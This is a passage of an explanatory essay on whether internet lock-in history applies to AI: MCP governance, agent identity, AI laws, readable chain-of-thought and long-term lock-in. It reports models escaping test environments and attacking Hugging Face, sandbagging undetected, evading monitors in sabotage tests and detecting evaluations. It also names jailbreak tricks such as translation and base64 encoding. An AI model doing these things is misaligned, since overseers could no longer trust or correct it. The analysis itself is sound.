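CaMeL also works poorly on requests such as "do whatever this email asks", where the user wants the data to act as instructions. AT&T never had this problem, because its customers did not need their conversations to control the switches. Agents appeal to people partly because they can read a message and work out what to do next, so completely separating instructions from data would make them less useful.

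The maker of an AI application could adopt a design like this without changing MCP or waiting for anyone else. The obstacles are cost and reduced capability, so prompt injection does not fit the usual account, in which an early protocol choice becomes too entrenched to undo.

### Who controls the protocol

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI, Google and other companies. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Agent2Agent joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026.

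The Agentic AI Foundation's charter limits its highest tier of membership to eight places, which are held by Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member to the governing board and one to the technical committee. Members of the next tier share a single seat on the board, and the lower tiers have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter because they contributed the original projects.

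Nobody outside MCP's leadership can remove its two lead maintainers, and only those two can propose changes to the governance rules. At the IETF, by contrast, a committee of randomly chosen participants appoints the leaders, and a similar committee can remove them. MCP's arrangement is unusual among company-backed software projects too. The core maintainers of PyTorch, an AI software library that also belongs to the Linux Foundation, can vote out the lead maintainer. Contributors to Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, elect their steering committee for two-year terms.

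Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that this concentration of power might help security. A small group can add a protective feature to the specification and the official kits without persuading thousands of developers. Browser makers did something similar when they pushed websites towards HTTPS, and MCP's July redesign suggests that its leaders could too.

But a small group can also refuse to make a change, as Anthropic did when OX Security asked it to change how local servers start. Bucknall and colleagues worry that the leaders might reject a security feature that didn't suit their employers, and that other users couldn't overrule them. They do not claim that anyone has abused this authority. Dissatisfied developers could copy the code and start a rival protocol, but most of the companies that could help it succeed already back MCP.

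### One protocol, many assistants

David Clark, the internet's former chief protocol architect, is less worried about one company taking over. Woods (2026) reports in *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI* that Clark does not expect AI to be a "tippy" market, in which an early leader ends up with nearly all the users. People had to join Facebook to reach their friends there, but they can use Claude even if their friends use Gemini. In an earlier interview with Woods, Clark also welcomed companies' decisions to hand their AI protocols to the Linux Foundation, which he took as a sign that they wanted to keep the field open.

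Clark is describing the market for assistants, so his view is compatible with Bucknall and colleagues' concern about network effects in protocols. A person who uses Claude gains little when a neighbour starts using it too, but a company that writes an MCP server gains a lot when another assistant supports MCP, because it can then reach more customers with the same server. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, although a competitor had created it only four months earlier.

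A shared protocol can even help keep the market for assistants open. If the zookeeper changes assistants, she can connect the new one to the same zoo records. Email has worked like this for decades, with many competing providers using one set of protocols. But if every assistant depends on MCP, competition between them doesn't protect users from a bad decision about MCP itself.

Clark is more concerned about identity, which he and his colleagues left out of IP. He told Woods that "we better figure out how AI agents are identified" and asked whether someone could sue an agent that harmed them. He thinks the answers are "still up for grabs".

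MCP only partly shows who is behind a request. Since July 2026 every request has carried the client's name and version, but the client fills these in itself, as the sender of an IP packet fills in the source address. An OAuth login is stronger evidence because it shows that someone with access to an account gave permission, but it doesn't show that they wanted the particular action an agent then took.

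Identity is harder to establish when one agent passes a task to another. The zookeeper might let her agent spend up to $200 on fish, and that agent might then need to let a buying agent spend $50 of it. Zhou and colleagues report that the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, considers passing on limited permissions in this way an unsolved problem.

NIST began working on these questions in January 2026, when it asked for public comments on the security of AI agents. In February it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and it has published a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they may do. NIST cannot make MCP's maintainers adopt its ideas, but federal agencies could require verified identities for the agents they buy. That would create a first group of users, as the government's 2008 order to sign .gov names did for DNSSEC.

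When computer scientists argued about sender identification in Colorado in 1972, those who wanted to protect anonymity prevailed. Agents may allow a compromise that was harder to imagine then. A signed credential could prove which company is responsible for an agent without revealing the name of the person using it.

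## AI models and AI policy: where the comparison holds and where it fails

MCP is the part of AI that most resembles the early internet, but most people who cite the internet as a warning want to apply its lesson to AI models and the laws that govern them, rather than to protocols.

### Three arguments for acting early

Hendrycks and Mazeika, writing for researchers, argue that early work on safety can have "founder effects", a term from biology for the lasting influence of a population's first few members. Their main statistic concerns aircraft and doesn't carry over easily to AI. But they also describe how early research can help without lock-in. A company will weigh a safety feature's benefits against its cost, and researchers can reduce that cost in advance. Their example is anomaly detection, software that notices when a model meets a situation unlike those in its training. Researchers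 began working on it years ago, so it could be simple and reliable enough to write into regulations when a crisis makes politicians want to act.

The history of cryptography offers some support for this. In 1989 nobody had an efficient way to sign routing messages, but cryptographers later had quantum-resistant methods ready before anyone had built a quantum computer that could break the old ones.

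Hendrycks and Mazeika also worry about irreversible harm. In their formula, risk rises with the severity of a hazard and with people's exposure and vulnerability to it, and falls with their ability to cope. If people lose control of a very capable AI system, they may have no ability to cope. Engineers repaired many internet protocols after attackers had exploited them, and the web survived about twenty years of avoidable delay in adopting HTTPS. That record offers no reassurance about a harm that leaves nobody able to make repairs, and it isn't evidence that AI will cause such a harm.

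*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* applies the argument to lawmakers, warning that the "policy window" for AI, the period when early rules can still shape the technology, may not stay open indefinitely. Lawmakers should therefore plan for dangers that nobody has yet observed, including those that could arise when AI systems begin to interact over networks. If they don't, courts will have to fit old laws to new problems, as they did with the Morris worm.

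One of the report's own success stories suggests that rules can work even when they come long after a technology is introduced. It cites seat belts as a case where rules supported both innovation and public trust. The United States first required them in new cars in 1968, sixty years after Ford launched the Model T. The requirement could still work because a few manufacturers made most of the cars, and drivers eventually replaced their old ones.

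Williams-King and colleagues compare safety training for language models to adding security to BGP after networks had already adopted it. A developer first pre-trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and only then fine-tunes it for safety, for example by training it on harmful requests paired with suitable responses. Fine-tuning can cover only a small share of possible inputs, so attackers look for requests it missed. They can sometimes get a forbidden request through by translating it into another language or encoding it in base64, a format that turns data into a string of ordinary characters.

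These attacks reveal gaps in the training, but they don't show lock-in. BGP was hard to secure because tens of thousands of networks already used it. A developer who wants to address safety during pre-training can do so in the next model without asking anyone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) suggests that this has begun. It lists changes to the pre-training data among the reasons GPT-6 Astra follows its developers' intentions better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra much more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and an attacker needs only one method that works, so the results don't refute Williams-King and colleagues' prediction that attackers will keep winning until someone finds a more principled defence.

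Principled design is possible in ordinary software, but expensive. Williams-King and colleagues cite a 400,000-line NASA program that costs about $30 million a year, or $75 a line. It has 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, or four in total. At the average rate for professional software, 15 to 50 per thousand lines, it would have 6,000 to 20,000. But NASA's engineers can specify exactly what their program should do. Nobody can yet write such a specification for a model that has to answer any question in English, and starting earlier would not have solved that problem.

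### The case for light regulation

Other writers look at the same history and conclude that governments should hold back. Their favourite example is the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, released on July 1, 1997, in which the Clinton administration asked governments to let private companies lead. R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* recommends looking back to that period to repeat its success with AI. Rinehart (2024), in *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better*, counts the framework among the things Clinton got right. The Cato Institute has published a similar proposal for AI, which starts by reviewing the regulations that already apply. The Niskanen Center quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who believes the internet could have turned out very differently without the choices the United States made in the 1990s.

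Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) replies that this view "confuses outcome with origin". The government paid for the early internet and stopped older companies from shutting newcomers out. The ARPANET ran over a telephone network that had to serve customers on equal terms. In 1956 an antitrust settlement opened AT&T's patents to other companies, and in 1969 IBM began selling software separately from its computers. Later, a handful of companies used the internet's openness to dominate search, social media and online advertising. Brookings warns that companies with roots in that era increasingly control the chips, cloud computing and models that AI applications need.

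According to Woods, an economist told David Clark in 1995 that the internet's designers had made a mess of its "money routing protocols". Clark said he hadn't designed any, and the economist replied that this was his point. Companies such as Facebook later worked out how to make money flow through the network and became very powerful.

Neither side can use the Clinton framework to explain why the original protocols were open or why they were insecure, because it came fourteen years after the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP. The framework may have helped online business grow, but we can't tell how much because we can't observe what would have happened in the 1990s under stricter rules. Security also wasn't lightly regulated in 1997, since American companies still needed a licence to export strong encryption.

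The two lessons are also about different outcomes, growth and security. Someone can believe that light regulation helped online shops multiply and also that it let manufacturers sell cameras with factory-set passwords. Evidence that the internet grew quickly therefore doesn't refute the argument that it developed without enough security.

### Do AI models meet the conditions for lock-in?

Individual models don't last long. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model changes about every seven weeks. IPv4, by contrast, has been in use since 1983. But rapid replacement does not rule out lock-in, since typewriter makers also brought out new machines frequently while keeping the QWERTY layout. New AI models inherit a great deal from old ones. Most still use some form of the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers also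 reuse training data and methods, and sometimes train a new model on the outputs of an existing one (distillation).

AI developers can abandon inherited methods more easily than typists can abandon a keyboard layout. A developer who finds a better method can adopt it alone, and customers can keep typing their questions in ordinary English. The methods probably last mainly because they work. Customers' habits may be harder to change. Suppose a company lets an AI agent read all its email and then reorganises its work around what the agent can do. If the company later decides that this was unsafe, replacing the model won't help, and it will have to reorganise the work again.

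#### Who can make a change

Most people use the leading models as a service that runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can change a model for everyone at once. When OpenAI released Astra, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers did not intend) to all external use involving tools. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, but no customer had to install anything. On the internet, by contrast, each network must decide separately whether to filter source addresses.

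Developers lose this control when they publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can copy and run. If researchers later discover a dangerous flaw, the developer can release a safer version but can't recall the old one. People can also fine-tune their copies to remove the safety training. Developers also lose control if someone steals the weights, which is presumably one reason OpenAI now encrypts saved copies of its models.

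Publishing the weights of a model that can do serious damage is one of the few early choices in AI that nobody can reverse, because people who prefer the old model can keep their copies. The danger comes from these people, and most of the harm would fall on others, although better defences could reduce it over time. Lock-in doesn't describe this problem well, because ordinary users of an open model can move to a newer one whenever they like.

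#### The cost of switching

AI may also make switching easier. Porting a program means adapting it to a different programming language or kind of machine. Sumner, a programmer, reported in July 2026 that porting 535,496 lines of code had taken 11 days with the help of AI. That is almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than a person could write. One success doesn't show how often such projects fail, or how much checking the new code needs before anyone should rely on it.

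Cheaper programming would help most where adoption needs a push to get started. In the earlier example of ten organisations, a subsidy of just over 20 was enough to start a chain of adoption that reached them all. Suppose AI halves everyone's costs, so that the first three pay 7.5 each instead of 15. The first organisation still gains nothing by adopting alone, so someone must still give it a little over 7.5. The second then gains 10 at a cost of 7.5, so it joins without a subsidy, and so do the rest. This cuts the necessary subsidy by more than 60%.

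Halving the cost doesn't solve the problem of source-address filtering, because even at half price a network would be paying to protect others.

#### Testing in isolation

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that AI, unlike the internet, can be tested in isolation. The ARPANET was an experiment and a working network at the same time, whereas an AI developer can study a model on closed systems before anyone else uses it.

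The isolation has been imperfect. In 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems outside their test environments, and in July several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning to work out what had happened, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026).

A model may also behave differently during a test. Williams-King and colleagues compare this with malicious software that looks for signs of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts use to study suspicious programs. If the software finds a sign, such as an unusually small hard drive, it behaves harmlessly. The California report notes that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Even so, AI developers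 have a chance to find some dangers before release, which the internet's designers mostly lacked.

### Readable reasoning as an early choice

Having models write out their reasoning, which helped the Hugging Face investigators, may be one early choice with lasting effects. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before it answers, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. Developers adopted this method because it helped models solve harder problems, but it also lets people check what an AI agent is planning.

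In an ordinary Transformer, information passes once through a stack of layers, each performing a set of calculations, and the model then produces the next token (a word or part of one). OpenAI partly changed this process for Astra. A looped Transformer sends information through the same block of layers several times before producing the next token.

If a model has 100 layers and runs a block of 20 of them five times, it performs 80 + (5 × 20) = 180 layers of calculation for each token instead of 100. Some reasoning that would otherwise have appeared as text can then happen between tokens, as numbers that people can't read. Every Transformer does some calculation that people can't read, so readability is a matter of degree.

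Companies have good reasons to use looped models. Customers have been complaining about the price of advanced AI, and Kahn reports that looped models have matched ordinary ones in studies while using 50 to 90% less computing power. Looping also hides part of the reasoning, which makes it harder for a competitor to copy a model through distillation.

Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until models do all their reasoning in a form people can't read. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if early reports about Astra were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable. Pachocki agreed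 that monitoring could become harder, but for reasons unrelated to the architecture.

OpenAI's tests of Astra show that monitoring has already become harder. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and it is less likely to include incriminating information there. It could underperform without detection when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions.

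These tests don't separate the effect of looping from the effect of a more capable model, so they can't settle the argument between Pachocki and his critics. Pachocki's earlier work supports the general concern. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that he and other OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

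Readable reasoning fits poorly with the claim that early choices in AI tend to last. It came first and is the safer option, but experts fear that it will disappear, which suggests that it is not locked in.

The incentives resemble those for source-address filtering. A company that drops readable reasoning keeps the savings, while the public bears part of the added risk. The company bears some of it too, because it loses a way to monitor its own agents. OpenAI, for example, uses chains of thought to catch its agents misbehaving. A developer could return to ordinary text reasoning in its next model if it were willing to pay for the extra computing. That would become harder if customers came to depend on the lower prices, or if the best training methods worked only with loops. Unreadable reasoning could therefore become locked in later, but there is little sign of that yet.

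Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, has asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. The few companies that build the most capable models should find it easier to agree than the tens of thousands of networks that use BGP. Deciding what to measure is harder. A limit on the calculation between tokens would be fairly simple to define, but a model could comply with it and still write misleading text. OpenAI's results suggest that a useful standard would also have to test whether monitors can catch a model that is trying to evade them.

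### The first AI laws

A law can outlast many generations of models, so early legislation is another candidate for lock-in. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). That order was later cancelled and a bill with the same threshold was vetoed, but California's current law uses the threshold too.

| Measure | Date | Amount of training that brings a model within its scope | Outcome |
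|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | 2024 | More than 10²⁵ operations | In force |
| California bill SB 1047 | August 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations and a cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California law SB 53 | September 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |

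Reusing a familiar threshold for training compute spares lawmakers a debate over a new one and gives companies one less definition to learn. But the threshold may become a poor guide to danger. The California report explains that developers have been getting better results by using more computing power when a model runs, and that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen. As a result, a model below the threshold in 2028 could be more dangerous than one above it in 2024.

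The report recommends planning for this from the start by letting officials update the threshold and, if necessary, replace the measure itself. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, and the European Commission can adjust the EU threshold without a new law. The threshold should be easier to change than the length of an IPv4 address.

Internet rules have varied widely in how long they lasted. The 1994 wiretap law is still in force, partly because police use it and carriers have built its requirements into their equipment. The FCC's 2025 ruling on telecom security lasted ten months. American AI policy has so far looked more like the FCC ruling. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) say leaders have switched between promoting AI, leaving companies to regulate themselves, and considering strict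 approval before release. They want Congress to settle the matter with a law.

Voluntary agreements should be even easier to abandon than laws. Seven American companies made safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks, which describe the risks that would lead them to add protections or stop development. These promises have little legal force, but they can shape later laws. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a similar framework, which turned a format companies had developed themselves into a legal requirement.

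A voluntary accord can also delay legislation by making it seem unnecessary. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* argues that governments let online platforms write their own rules, which led to lost privacy, market concentration and misinformation, and that letting AI companies do the same would repeat the mistake. Stricter rules might not have prevented all of these harms, but a voluntary promise does little to restrain a company that can profit by breaking it.

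Governments are at least paying attention to AI sooner than they did to the internet. Clark told Woods that the internet's designers were "just twelve dudes in a room" and that nobody outside cared in the 1970s. He thinks regulators are now acting within a few years because they know they came to the internet too late and understood too little about it. Acting early avoids the delay but may mean regulators understand even less, as Collingridge's dilemma would predict.

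This favours early laws that produce information. The California report recommends requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, collecting reports of harmful incidents, and protecting employees who raise concerns. SB 53 includes versions of all three. A legislature can repeal such rules with little harm if they prove unnecessary, and it will have better evidence for stricter ones if they reveal a serious problem.

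### From decades to centuries

Some writers believe that AI could set the course of civilisation for far longer than any technology has lasted. The philosopher William MacAskill argues this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), responding to the objection that the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade unless it prevents human extinction. He looks for events that could easily turn out differently, would have effects lasting for a large part of civilisation's remaining life, and would predictably make the future better or worse.

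MacAskill expects such events to remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future this century, considerably narrowing the range of ways things could eventually turn out. This is his personal judgement, not the output of a model.

He takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly all mental tasks. The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run drops sharply. This differs from the lock-in of people who are stuck with an inferior messaging app and would all gain by leaving together. Under the paper's definition, a dictator who could change his regime tomorrow but never will has locked it in, even though he isn't stuck with a regime he wants to change.

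MacAskill summarises their main example. Imagine a government so powerful that it has no rivals and wants to make its constitution permanent:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
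4. As the working version learns and changes, it reloads the original to check that the goals are still the same.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means. Other technologies might have similar effects. Rulers who never died could keep their power, and a state that could choose its future citizens' values would not have to fear rebellion.

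The obvious objection is that nothing in politics has ever lasted like this. MacAskill replies that a ball on a roulette wheel also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. He thinks the causes of upheaval could run out. A society that had made every possible discovery would face no disruption from new inventions, and a government without rivals would face no invasion. The comparison illustrates his claim but doesn't support it, because we already know that a roulette wheel will stop but not that political upheaval will.

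#### Can short-term power become permanent?

A government may not need permanent control at the start. It could use 10 secure years to arrange another 20, then use those to arrange 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten periods, each twice as long as the one before, would total 10,230 years.

Whether this works depends on how quickly the danger falls. Each period is twice as long as the one before, so if the government has a constant 5% chance of losing power in each period, the danger per year keeps halving. Even at that rate, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten periods and a 36% chance of surviving twenty, and it almost certainly falls in the end. If the chance of losing power starts at 5% and halves with each period, the government has about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

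Critics doubt that any power could become so secure. Responding to an earlier version of the argument in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson said that only one of the scenarios MacAskill had described seemed remotely capable of producing this result. In that scenario, which Hanson considers unlikely, a single AI system improves itself extremely fast and takes over. He added that even a ruler of the whole Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That would contradict the claim that control could last forever, but it would be little consolation to anyone living under the ruler before then. Some supporters also admit that the argument is incomplete. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls the blog's earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

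#### What the internet can show

The ARPANET switched to TCP/IP in 1983, and 43 years of use is weak evidence about the next thousand years. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a crude rule for estimating how much longer something will last when we know only how long it has lasted so far. If 2026 is a random moment in the life of TCP/IP, the protocols have a 95% chance of lasting between one and about 1,700 more years, and about a 4% chance (43 ÷ 1,043) of lasting at least another thousand. Even 4% is probably too high, because people discuss TCP/IP as an example of persistence only because it has lasted. The protocol it replaced, NCP, lasted little more than a decade.

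The reasons for persistence also differ. IPv4 has survived because nobody can make everyone else give it up, whereas MacAskill's permanent constitution would survive because one government could make everyone keep it. Powerful gatekeepers often ended bad arrangements on the internet, as browser makers did with SSL 3.0, but in his scenario the most powerful party would prevent change. Forty years of slow protocol upgrades therefore provide almost no evidence about how long such a government would last.

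The American constitution, which MacAskill mentions, is a closer historical comparison. Its framers passed on some of their values for well over two centuries, although Americans have amended it 27 times and fought a civil war over slavery.

The internet gives one reason to doubt that keeping a text unchanged would keep its effects the same. The format of an IPv4 address has not changed since 1981. Back then, an address normally identified one computer. Now that households and internet providers use address translation, it may stand for a family's devices or dozens of unrelated customers. An AGI enforcing a permanent constitution would also have to apply old words to things their authors never imagined. Reloading the original AGI would show how it interprets those words, but its answer might still differ from the one the authors would have given.
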